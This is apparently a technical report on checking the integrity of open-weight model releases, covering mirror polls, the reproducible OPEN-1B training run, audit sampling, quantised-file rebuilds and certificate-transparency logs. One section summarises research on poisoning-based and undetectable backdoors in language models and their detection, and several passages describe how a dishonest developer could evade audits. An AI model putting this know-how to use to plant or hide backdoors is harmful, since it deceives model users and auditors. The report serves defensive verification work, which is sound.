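Votes use almost no bandwidth because they contain one hash per file. The 48-hour figure comes from the 2003 ratio, in which a poller spends 1,040 seconds per voter on content that takes 120 seconds to hash. A closed group can skip that work. If 12 institutions each called one poll every 100 days and all the others voted, each would read the model 12 times in that period, using a little over eight hours of disk time. Checking 600 such models, enough to fill a CLOCKSS site, would keep two or three disks busy continuously, fewer than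 the site needs to store the 300 terabytes.

The computing load is therefore no obstacle for a small group, but it is a problem for a mirror that answers challenges from strangers, because a request takes almost no work to send and 42 minutes of disk time to answer. About 35 requests a day would keep one disk busy all day. A public challenge service for models would need something like the 2005 limits on invitations.

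LOCKSS saves work in one kind of poll by hashing only a random selection of files. Rosenthal and colleagues say these polls can show that a library probably holds a journal, but don't work as integrity checks. If a poll samples a tenth of a model's files and an attacker has changed only one, such as the chat template, the poll will miss the change nine times out of ten.

LOCKSS makes up for this with a local check. Each library compares its files with digests it stored when it collected them, and a mismatch moves that unit up the queue for a full poll. Since an intruder might change the digest along with the file, a match only postpones the poll. A model with a signed and logged digest doesn't have this weakness, so a single 42-minute read of the local copy replaces the poll. Polls are worth running mainly for the many releases that nobody signed.

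Models are easier to compare than journals in one respect, because untampered copies of a weight file are identical byte for byte. Untampered copies of a journal article differ because publishers' websites insert text such as the name of the subscribing library, which the software must filter out before hashing.

### Differences between journals and models

The 34% result came from a network of 1,000 members, in which an attacker couldn't predict who would vote. Hardly any model has that many independent, long-term holders. In a group of 12, every member is a likely voter in every poll, so random selection adds little protection. The voting rule still helps, because with 11 votes and a tolerance of three dissenting votes, an attacker would need eight hostile voters to replace a copy unnoticed, and four false votes would be enough to raise an alarm.

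Library readers use their own library's copy, which the polls protect. People who want a model usually download it from the host, and polls among mirrors never examine the host's file. To check that file, at least one mirror would have to download the model regularly as an ordinary user does, preferably from an address the host doesn't recognise.

Timing also matters more for models than for journals. A journal volume is eventually complete, and the LOCKSS designers could assume that a preserved document never needs to change quickly. A model's "main" branch may change several times in a month, and many people download a new release within days, long before a quarterly poll would check it. The holders could treat each full commit hash as a separate unit, but they would have to store every version. The CLOCKSS practice of comparing copies on arrival suits models better. If three institutions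 downloaded each new release over different networks and compared digests the same day, they could catch a host that sent one of them a different file.

The commitment to keep copies is the hardest part of this system to reproduce for AI models. Publishers sign agreements that give CLOCKSS permanent preservation rights, and some 300 libraries support the archive. Nobody has promised to keep old versions of open-weight models, so a volunteer can delete one at any time to free half a terabyte of disk space.

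## Experiments in rebuilding a model from its declared inputs

Copy checks, logs and polls can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the first published file. Detecting one requires examining the finished weights or the process that made them.

A very small amount of poisoned data can create such a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the training data they hid documents where gibberish followed a trigger phrase, so that the finished model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.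 A hundred documents didn't work reliably. Gibberish is a mild harm, and a subtler behaviour or a much larger model might need more documents.

Examining a model's weights may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test of its outputs will find, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. For certain simple networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data, because the attacker runs the correct algorithm on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. This second proof doesn't cover large language models, so backdoors in those models may be easier to find.

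Practical detectors have a mixed record. In a 2023 contest, entrants tried to recover triggers that the organisers had planted in language models. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the real triggers, roughly what random sentences resembling known triggers would score, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) did far better in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, using a model's internal signals to detect almost perfectly when a prompt had set off the hidden behaviour. But they had planted the backdoors themselves, and the method works only when the trigger appears, which is too late for someone deciding whether to trust a file. Zingg and colleagues concluded in 2026 that a user would struggle to identify a poisoned model even with its data and training code.

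### Reproducible builds in software

A compiled program is about as hard to read as a weight file, so software developers check it by rebuilding it from the source code. Ordinary builds rarely match at first. The compiler may write the current time or the name of the folder it ran in into the program, or process files in whatever order the disk supplied them. Liu and Tsai explain that developers remove such details or fix them in advance, then make the rest of the build environment irrelevant or record it so that others can recreate it. Debian keeps that record in .buildinfo files. When two builds still differ, the program diffoscope shows where.

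Models are harder because the numbers themselves vary from run to run. A checker can ignore a timestamp, but not the weights.

### Why a second training run gives different weights

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation. Suppose a computer kept three significant digits and had to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last few.

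Training adds up long lists of numbers. A GPU, the chip that does most of this arithmetic, splits each list across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the chip. Because the sums are rounded, a different order can change the last digit of the total. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the difference carries forward. Two untampered runs on different chips therefore end with different weights and different digests.

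Most training software has a "deterministic" setting, but it makes a run repeatable only on the same machine. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn set out to get identical results on different machines. Gensyn has written a library of reproducible operations called RepOps. The table lists the main causes of mismatches and how the team removes each one.

| Cause | Why results differ | The fix |
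|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Each kind of chip groups long sums in its own way | One fixed order on all hardware |
| Multiplying and then adding | Some chips round once, others after each operation | Always round twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Apple GPUs treat them as zero, while Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors keep them | Treat them as zero everywhere |
| Random numbers | Chips produce different sequences from the same starting value, or seed | Compute each number directly from the seed and its position |
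| Order of the training data | It changes with the number of GPUs | Fix one sequence first, then divide it among the GPUs |
| Division | Processors divide, while Nvidia GPUs multiply by a rounded reciprocal | Always multiply by the same reciprocal |

To get the same answer on every chip, the faster or more precise chips have to match the behavior of the least capable one, as with the rule for numbers near zero.

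### Earlier methods that accepted a near match

Before anyone could repeat training exactly on different hardware, researchers tried to check it approximately. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and a record of the data used. A verifier repeats selected stretches of the training and accepts the run if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

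A comparison between a rebuilt model and the released one has to tolerate honest rounding differences, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that forged proofs of training that allow such a tolerance. A near match is also weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, since a few hundred training documents can plant one.

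Srivastava's team instead had the trainer help the auditor reproduce the rounding. The trainer computes at higher precision than the final model needs and rounds at set points. Whenever the choice was close, it records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. With this method the team exactly reproduced the training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, across three types of Nvidia GPU.

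Zingg and colleagues review two other approaches. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that it followed the recipe, but producing one takes too much computation to be practical. In attested training, a protected area of a chip runs the training and signs a statement of what it ran. So far this has worked only for small models and for further training of existing ones, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer.

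### Training and replaying OPEN-1B

OPEN-1B is a 1.61-billion-parameter language model that Gensyn trained with RepOps so that outsiders could check every step. Six machines with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each processed 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The run took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of actual training. In most steps, the cluster read about 4.7 million tokens and used them to update the weights.

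After every step, the software hashed the data just read, the weights, the adjustments, and the training algorithm's running averages. Gensyn published these hashes, a full checkpoint for every 100 steps, the complete pretraining dataset, and the training code.

To replay a step, an auditor's computer does the following:

1. It loads the state of the model before the step.
2. It works out which data each of the 48 GPUs read.
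3. It does each GPU's share of the calculation in turn, adding the results in the order the cluster used.
4. It updates the weights, computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

Donaghy and colleagues provide software that does this on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

In their speed tests, one eight-GPU machine processed 42,100 tokens a second, so a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step. But checkpoints come only every 100 steps, so an auditor checking step 150 must first replay steps 101 to 149. Replaying all 100 steps between two checkpoints would take an H100 about a day, and the whole run about 880 days. A home computer would take longer.

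The run partly tested the method in practice. Engineering problems interrupted training, so the team completed it in seven segments, restarting from the latest checkpoint each time. They checked each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the interruption. This shows that the cluster could repeat its own work, which is easier than someone else repeating it on different hardware.

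It is unclear how many steps outsiders have replayed. The paper came out with the model and gives no count, and no later count seems to be public.

### What reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues report that PyTorch, the standard training software, is about five times as fast as their reproducible training with RepOps. On 48 GPUs, PyTorch processed 1,136,000 tokens a second and RepOps 217,500. These figures exclude hashing, which an audit requires. With a hash after every step, as in the released run, RepOps slowed to 169,400 tokens a second, so PyTorch would have been nearly seven times as fast and could have finished the run in about four days. The team expects to eliminate most of the slowdown from hashing by moving the hashing onto the GPUs.

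Reproducibility also lowered the model's quality. RepOps was slower still with the usual 16-bit numbers, so the team used 8-bit numbers in most of the network. By the end of training, the model's prediction error was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same design trained in PyTorch with 16-bit numbers. Because the software was slow and the budget limited, the team also trained the model on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

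These drawbacks are acceptable for a demonstration but would deter a company competing on quality. Zingg and colleagues consider verifiable training workable for models of around a billion parameters but not yet efficient enough for the most advanced ones.

### How many steps need auditing

A dishonest developer could replace the weights with a doctored set at a single training step, then train honestly from there and publish correct hashes for everything that follows. Replaying any other step would not reveal the replacement.

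If auditors pick a of the N steps at random and replay them honestly, they miss the false step with probability 1 − q, where q = a/N is the share of steps audited. Auditing half the run therefore gives an even chance of catching the swap.

Several false steps are easier to catch than one. If b of them are scattered through a long run, the probability that all of them go undetected is about (1 − q)^b.

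| Share of steps honestly audited | One false step escapes | Ten scattered false steps all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 5% | Less than one in a trillion |

Because of how the checkpoints are spaced, it makes sense for auditors to replay whole stretches of 100 steps. Ten false steps within one stretch are then no easier to catch than one. An attacker who can do everything in a single step would do so anyway, so the middle column is the one to rely on. To cut the attacker's chance of escaping detection to 5%, auditors would need about 840 days of H100 time, or one day each from roughly 770 volunteers with an H100.

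The formula also assumes that auditors choose their steps unpredictably. If the developer's software assigned the steps, it could keep every auditor away from the false one. The developer could also invent auditors who claim to have checked that step, so a public coverage map needs the same safeguards against false names as a list of mirrors does.

Reports of a mismatch are more trustworthy than reports of a match. Anyone can repeat the disputed part of the training, so one honest auditor can expose the developer even if many dishonest auditors vouch for that part. This works only if the published hashes stay fixed. Otherwise, a developer could quietly replace them after a failed audit and might claim that the auditor had used the wrong file. Entering the hashes in a transparency log before the audits begin would prevent this.

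### What a complete audit would still miss

Donaghy's team claims that bit-for-bit checking guarantees that the model was trained exactly as declared. This depends on RepOps, a library that their paper describes as proprietary. Gensyn used it for the training run and auditors use it for the replays, so a mistake or hidden instruction in it could affect both in the same way, and the hashes would still match. Outsiders could test for this by writing their own version and replaying some steps with it. The paper gives the order of additions between GPUs in enough detail to copy, but only summarises the arithmetic inside each chip.

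A full audit would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned data in the declared dataset. That dataset contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages, from four public collections. Gensyn relied on cleaning by the collections' makers and added three simple filters: a minimum quality score for educational pages, limits on the licence and size of code files, and the removal of empty documents. If 250 poisoned documents got through, they would make up less than one in a million of the total. Every auditor would train on them just as Gensyn did and get the same backdoored weights.

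Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't remove biases, but they say an auditor can be certain which ones may be present. That goes too far, because an auditor can know every document in a collection without knowing what a model will learn from all of them together. The audit does rule out secret data. If somebody later finds poisoned documents, the fixed data order also shows whether the model trained on them and at which step.

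A rebuild would reproduce the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described if the developer could choose every random number freely and list those choices among the inputs. Donaghy's team derives all the randomness from one published seed, 42, so a developer could at most try many seeds and keep a convenient one.

The audit covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train a chat model further on example conversations and human or automated ratings, and nobody has yet published a replay of those stages for OPEN-1B. Zingg and colleagues note that even fully open projects often train on text from another language model whose own data is secret. A rebuild could confirm that the developer used that text, but it would not show where the text's contents came from.

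### Settling a dispute about a training run

When an auditor's result differs from the developer's, repeating the whole run to decide who is right would be slow, and the third result might match neither. Srivastava and colleagues describe using a binary search to find where two runs diverged. Gensyn's *Verde* presents a similar protocol for a marketplace the company is building, where strangers sell computing power and buyers must be able to check the work.

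Suppose the two parties agree on the starting weights but disagree on the weights after 100,000 steps. They first commit to their hashes for every step, so that neither can change them later. A referee then asks both for the hash after step 50,000. If the hashes match, the first disagreement came later; otherwise, it came at or before that step. The referee repeats the question at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement.

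Each round halves the range. Since 2^17 is 131,072, about 17 rounds are enough to find the first step at which the parties disagree. They agree on the weights going into that step and disagree on those coming out. A similar search within the step finds a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, for which they agree on the inputs but not the outputs. The referee recomputes that operation and rejects the party that got it wrong.

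One honest party is enough to defeat a false result, because disputes are settled by a calculation rather than a vote. Nine dishonest parties who agreed on a false result would each lose to a tenth who had done the work correctly. A rule that accepts a result when seven of ten witnesses agree tolerates fewer dishonest parties. If every party makes the same mistake or joins in the same fraud, there is no dispute and the false result stands.

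The method depends on arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine. Without it, two honest parties would probably disagree within the first few steps, and the referee would reject one of them over a rounding difference. Bisection saves work only for the referee, because the honest party must still have repeated the run. For OPEN-1B, the published hashes make bisection unnecessary, because an auditor replaying a stretch of the run sees the first mismatch as soon as it occurs. Anyone who doubts the result can replay that one step.

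### Rebuilding quantised copies

Rebuilding a quantised copy takes far less computing than retraining a model, but missing information is an obstacle. Liu and Tsai found information missing from all 198 of the GGUF repositories they examined.

The 198 repositories came from 61 publishers and were among the 200 most downloaded in August 2026; the other two contained no weight file. For each repository, the researchers chose one typical file and downloaded only its first few megabytes, which list its settings. They then checked whether an outsider could find the original weights, the version of the conversion program, any calibration file, and details of the computer and compiler.

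Outsiders could get the weights and calibration data for up to 148 of the repositories. No repository declared the compiler and its settings, although nineteen model cards named the program's version. The GGUF format has no field for the compiler or its settings, which partly explains the score of zero. The score doesn't mean that the files are impossible to reproduce.

The researchers tested this by rebuilding files from four of the repositories, all by one converter who discloses more than most. Even with the converter's own full-precision copy, calibration file and program version, they could not reproduce any of the four popular four-bit files by following the model card alone. On an Arm computer with default settings, only 140 of the 335 blocks of weights in one file matched.

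Two undisclosed settings explained most of the mismatches. The converter had stored some blocks at higher precision than the file's label implied. The other setting was whether the compiler combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once, which varies between compilers (see the table above). With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an Intel-type processor and five on an Arm one. For the smallest model, none of the converter's 23 quantised versions matched from the label alone, but all 23 matched once the researchers supplied the missing precision settings.

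Two of the three failures on Arm were harmless, because the files differed only in one block that stored the same numbers as different bytes. The third file failed on both kinds of processor. It came from an older version of the program, which adapts itself to the computer that compiles it. The researchers tried six configurations, but none reproduced the file.

Mismatches between untampered builds are easy to prevent in newer versions of the program. When the researchers converted one model on both kinds of computer, three of the four file types they tried differed. All four matched after they told the compiler not to combine operations. This made the model's predictions 0.06% worse by a standard measure, which is within the noise. The program doesn't use this setting by default.

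Calibration files are harder to verify. The researchers recomputed one from the text that its model card linked to, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 blocks in the quantised model. An exact rebuild therefore requires the converter's own calibration file, and the checker has no exact way to confirm that the converter computed it honestly.

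Accepting close matches would leave room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could change about 0.2% of a model's weights by one step each in the storage format and stay within the variation between untampered builds. The room for tampering grows with the number of build environments the checker allows.

All of these rebuilds started from the converter's full-precision copy, not the developer's release. In a separate test on an older model, the researchers converted the developer's own files and exactly reproduced the converter's full-precision copy. But none of their attempts to rebuild that model's four-bit file matched, so they have not yet traced any four-bit file back to its developer's release.

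## Measurements of certificate and software logs in use

Logging a release helps users only if the log keeps working, users' software requires releases to be logged, and somebody reads the entries. The best evidence on these conditions comes from the web's certificate logs, which hold billions of entries. The main browsers have required certificates to be logged since 2018. Logs for software packages and phone firmware are newer, and researchers have studied them much less.

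### How much monitors miss

The logs are too large for most website owners to read themselves. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports that 88 public logs held 2.87 billion entries, nearly 16 terabytes, in October 2018. Even the smallest set of logs covering almost every certificate Chrome accepted was growing by 28 gigabytes a day. Most owners therefore rely on monitoring services that copy the logs and let customers search for a domain.

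Li's team tested five of these services on the 1,000 most visited websites. Nobody has a definitive list of a site's certificates, so they pooled the results from all five, removed duplicates, and counted how much of the pool each service had missed. The pool contained 382,051 certificates for 982 sites. Censys missed the least, at 12.6%, while Google's search missed 52.3%. The pool grew with each service the researchers added, so some certificates were probably missing from all five.

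The services did better on 5,000 less popular sites, which have fewer certificates each. Censys missed 1% or less of the certificates in every group of these sites, and Google missed between 7% and 22%. The researchers traced some of the gaps to crt.sh, which had left some entries unprocessed for more than a year, and to Google's search, which often omitted certificates that were in the logs only as precertificates.

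SSLMate, one of the monitoring companies, disputes the results. In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked a mailing list for people who work with the logs whether anyone had a remedy. SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, replied that the researchers had read only the first page of the company's multi-page results. He said they had also counted certificates that no browser would accept, and precertificates that SSLMate leaves out because it returns the finished certificate instead. According to Ayer, they never produced a browser-acceptable certificate that SSLMate had missed.

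Ayer has a commercial interest, but a later study largely supports this defence. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched six services for about 4,000 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates. Four members of the team also worked on the first study.

| Service | Missed on at least one day | Never returned in 52 days | Time by which nearly all late certificates appeared |
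|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | More than 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 days |

SSLMate does poorly in the first column, but about four-fifths of its misses came from searches that ended in an error message, which tells the customer that the list is incomplete. The rest were late. Customers of Entrust and Facebook got no such warning when Entrust cut off every search at 5,000 results and Facebook lost certificates from results that ran to several pages.

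A predictable gap is more dangerous than a random one because an attacker can deliberately exploit it. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, although browsers ignore case in domain names. A fraudulent certificate with a few capitals in the domain name would have worked in a browser but not appeared in the domain owner's search results.

Reporting the faults had mixed results. Facebook took almost ten months to fix its paging fault and then capped each search at 10,000 results, oldest first, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates. Google replied that its service wasn't a monitor in the technical sense and shouldn't be used for deep security analysis. Delays continued into December 2025, when a contributor to *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025) noted that crt.sh still lacked a certificate that SSLMate already had.

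An owner can search several services and compare the answers. Sun's team wrote a program that does this, downloading about 1.2 megabytes per domain each round. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) works out how an owner could show that a hired monitor had failed to report a rogue certificate, which would also let several monitors check each other.

Dahlberg and Pulls (2018), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, propose a way to use the service without having to trust it. The log would sort each new batch of entries by domain name and sign a hash of the sorted batch. The service could then prove to a domain owner that it had left nothing out. But the scheme needs logs that follow version 2.0 of the standard, which no log operator adopted, partly because it was incompatible with existing systems.

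Sigstore's log records model signatures alongside those for all other software. A log for AI models alone would be easier to read. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files. If each had an entry the size of an average certificate record, about 6 kilobytes, the whole log would take up 11 gigabytes. A publisher could download it in minutes and wouldn't need a monitoring service.

### How logs have failed

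Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025. After 16 of them, browsers could no longer rely on the affected log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Ended the log's use |
|---|---|---|
| The log promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
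| The log signed tree heads that contradict each other | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry didn't match the signed tree | 1 | 1 |
| Someone may have obtained the signing key | 1 | 1 |

Only the last of these was a security breach. Most of the others came from how operators had built the logs. Many logs immediately sign a promise to add a certificate, then add it later in a batch, so a server that crashes or falls behind in the meantime can fail to add it. Ayer recommends that a log sign a promise only after it has stored a tree head covering the entry. Together with simpler storage and software that tolerates configuration mistakes, this would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

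A split view would leave contradictory tree heads as evidence, but the known cases of contradictory tree heads were accidents. In 2016 an operator used a working log's key for a test log. In 2017 an operator mishandled a database recovery, and in 2020 another connected a test log to a working log's storage. An outsider can't tell such a mistake from an attack by looking at the signatures, so browser makers have to stop trusting the log either way.

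On 30 June 2021, Google's monitoring and several outsiders noticed that an entry in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, no longer matched its hash. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explains that one bit of the stored hash had flipped before the log built its tree on top of it. The likely cause was faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. The error ended the log, because repairing it would have required DigiCert to find an entry that produced the wrong hash, which is infeasible for the same reason that an attacker can't forge an entry. The operator of another log, Nimbus 2018, could correct an earlier error because it was in the copy of an entry that the server handed out and not in the tree.

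In May 2020 DigiCert shut down its CT2 log after concluding that flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers, might have exposed the log's signing key (DigiCert, 2020). It did not believe that anyone had misused the key, but it told certificate authorities to replace any promises the log had made since the previous afternoon to include certificates. Comparing tree heads wouldn't have helped, because a thief with the key could sign such promises without adding the certificates to any tree, and the public log would look normal.

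Database failures have also left copies incomplete. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) wrote that Chrome retired several Yeti logs after DigiCert reported in September 2022 that it couldn't recover their databases. Participants in *Yeti CT log database issue* (2022) found that crt.sh was far behind in copying one of these logs and that Google's mirror was behind too. Copies in other logs limit the damage, since authorities have to submit each certificate to more than one log. Chrome also retired Yeti 2025 after Ibarra Lopez (2025) reported errors that nobody could repair, in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.

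Website visitors rarely notice when a log fails. Ayer reports in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) that the 2021 failure had no effect on visitors. Under Chrome's rules, a promise that a log made before its retirement still counts towards the required number if at least one of the certificate's other promises comes from a log still in good standing. A certificate with promises only from logs A and B therefore keeps working if Chrome retires A, but visitors would see an error page if Chrome retired B as well. Users' software for checking models would need a similar rule, or the failure of one log could make every release recorded in it unusable.

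Chrome's monitoring finds many of the faults. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, reports that Chrome requires each log to be available 99% of the time and to have no errors in its contents. An automatic system tests availability, inclusion and consistency, and Chrome's security engineers take turns responding to alerts, with a target response time of 24 hours. According to Transparency.dev, these checks were meant to catch malicious operators but in practice have caught honest mistakes.

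### The move to a simpler log design

Browser makers and log operators began replacing the original log design in 2025. The original logs run as databases that answer each request, while the new kind, called static-ct-api, publishes its tree as fixed files that any web server can deliver and any cache can store. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* also requires new logs to add entries within a minute, where older logs typically had a day. This removes most of the period in which a bad certificate can be in use before it appears in a log.

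Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was early to replace its older logs. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that they would stop accepting entries on 30 November 2025 and shut down on 28 February 2026. *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* (McPherrin, 2025) reported in early December that two new logs, Sycamore and Willow, had taken over.

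Chrome at first required every certificate to have a promise from at least one log of the older design, in case the new software failed or monitors couldn't yet read its logs. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* that Chrome drop this rule. By then Chrome accepted new-design logs from three operators, who used two different programs, and the operators of many major monitors had said they could read these logs. By June 2026, Chrome's policy no longer contained the rule.

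During the change, the monitoring service MerkleMap refused to support the new logs, calling them a step backward in its *Static Certificate Transparency*. As a result, it can no longer see certificates that authorities send only to those logs. A contributor to *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* warned that if logs shut down before browsers formally retire them, browsers might trust certificates that monitors can no longer retrieve.

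In December 2025 Ayer searched SSLMate's copy of every log, a 51-terabyte database, and found 16 certificate authorities issuing certificates that some or all browsers would reject. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reports that most had relied on logs that not every browser recognised yet, including two Google logs that became usable 40 days late because somebody had set the wrong timer. Another authority left out a field that the new logs return, which invalidated the logs' signatures. Five authorities had fixed their systems by the time the article appeared.

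Browsers enforce logging, and a mistake immediately harms the owner of the website. Ayer was also able to trace the mistakes to named companies within days, using only public data. Hosts that plan to refuse unsigned models should expect similar mistakes from honest publishers.

### What users' software checks

Hicks reports that most clients never request inclusion proofs directly. Hardenize, a security company, explains that logs weren't built to handle traffic from every browser. Chrome's audits of the logs' promises therefore go through Google, and initially covered only people who had already agreed to share data with the company. *Chrome CT Policy Update* cites these audits as one reason Chrome no longer requires a promise from a Google log. However, the audits can't detect an attack that deceives only people outside the audited group.

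Browsers never widely adopted gossip, though a few monitors did compare tree heads with one another. Li's team looked at the published results from one of them, run by Graham Edgecombe, and found no log that had given different monitors different versions. This is good evidence about what the logs show to known monitors, but little evidence about what they show to a single user.

Witnesses are in regular use mainly in smaller systems such as Sigsum. Chrome's policy for ordinary certificates doesn't require their countersignatures. That may change with Merkle Tree Certificates, a design for certificates with quantum-resistant signatures. These signatures are long, and Transparency.dev estimates that simply substituting one of them would make log entries more than eight times as large.

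In the new design, each authority keeps its own log. It adds a certificate to the log, signs the log's new state, and sends the new entries to mirrors and witnesses, which countersign that state. The certificate's presence in the log proves that the authority issued it, so the browser checks inclusion itself instead of relying on a promise of inclusion.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard published in July 2026. Chrome will use this design for its quantum-resistant certificates, and *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) invited organisations to apply from that month to act as test countersigners. Certificate authorities will at first have to run mirrors for one another, because few others have a reason to pay for them. The countersigners will then be competitors in the same industry. This is better than one company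 checking itself, but it is unclear how independent they will be.

### Logs for software

The developers of the Go programming language went further than browser makers. Since 2019, Google has run a log called the checksum database, which records a digest for each version of each public Go package. When a programmer adds a package, Go's standard tool looks up its digest, checks the inclusion proof, and checks that the log extends the version the tool last received. The tool refuses downloaded code that doesn't match the digest. These checks are on by default, though programmers can switch them off and usually do for private code.

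Go's log doesn't require package authors to sign anything. It records the digest that Google's servers computed when somebody first requested a package version, so everyone afterwards gets the same code as the first person, but it can't show whether the author meant to publish that code. An author would have to check the log to find a version that somebody else had released under the package's name.

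Rekor, Sigstore's log, records who signed a file. The Sigstore project runs it under the Open Source Security Foundation, and anyone can add an entry. Sigstore's tools check the log entry when a user verifies a signature, but most software installers don't require this check. Sigstore provides a program that searches the log for a given signer's entries. No study like Li's seems to have measured how many signers use this program or whether it finds all their entries.

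Google has also logged digests of the system software for its Pixel phones since the Pixel 6 came out in 2021. The phone checks Google's signature before it starts but doesn't check the log, so an owner has to use a computer to compare the installed software with the log.

| Log | Who runs it | What happens without a valid entry | Who could recognise a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Several companies and a non-profit | The browser rejects a certificate without promises | The domain's owner |
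| Go packages | Google | Go's tool refuses the package by default | The package's author |
| Rekor | The Sigstore project | Verification fails, if the user runs it | The person named as signer |
| Pixel software | Google | Nothing, unless the owner checks by hand | Google |

Go's tool is the most useful example for AI releases to follow, because it checks proofs automatically. A program that downloads models could do the same with little extra traffic.

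### Attacks that leave no entry

Studies of logs can count missing search results, missed deadlines and days offline, but not attacks on people whose software never required a log entry. There are many such people, even in the certificate system. Chrome stops enforcing logging if it hasn't received a new list of trusted logs for 70 days, so that outdated copies don't reject certificates from logs missing from their lists. Much of the software that connects to websites isn't a browser and may not check for a log's promise to include the certificate. Until recently, authorities could also leave a certificate out of the logs if a customer asked. DigiCert ended that option for its public certificates in June 2026.

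That change only constrains authorities that follow the rules. An attacker who controls an authority's signing key can still make a certificate, keep it out of every log and use it against software that doesn't check for logging, and no monitor would detect it. Most people who download models are now exposed in the same way, since almost none of the software they use refuses a file that has no log entry.

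## Measurements of model hosts and public datasets

Files on Hugging Face change often and publishers seldom mark a new version, which makes models without log entries more of a worry. The studies that counted the changes date from 2023 and 2024, when the site was much smaller than it is now.

### How often released models change

In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models and counted 1,282,874 changes to their files. The commits had no version tags, so they looked for changes in the files' hashes.

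| Type of file | Share of all changes | Average changes per model that had any |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 40.9% | 12 |
| Data and configuration | 33.9% | 10 |
| Documentation | 10.7% | 4 |
| Code | 0.7% | 4 |
| Other | 13.8% | 19 |

Weight files changed most often, followed closely by configuration files. Publishers often keep the chat template in a configuration file, so changes to the file that could hide a template backdoor are also common.

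Only 3,471 of the models, or 6.64%, had a version such as "v1.2" in their names. The researchers compare this with the 524,419 changes to weight files and conclude that names reflect 0.66% of the changes. That somewhat exaggerates the problem, because replacing a model stored in, say, 30 weight files counts as 30 changes but produces only one new version.

The paper also says that 32.81% of the models had changes to their weight files, which looks like a labelling mistake. The equivalent figures for the five file types add up to exactly 100%, which shares of models wouldn't do, because one model can have changes of several types. Dividing 524,419 changes by the average of 12 per model gives about 43,700 models, or 84% of the sample. That share is so high that the count probably includes many first uploads.

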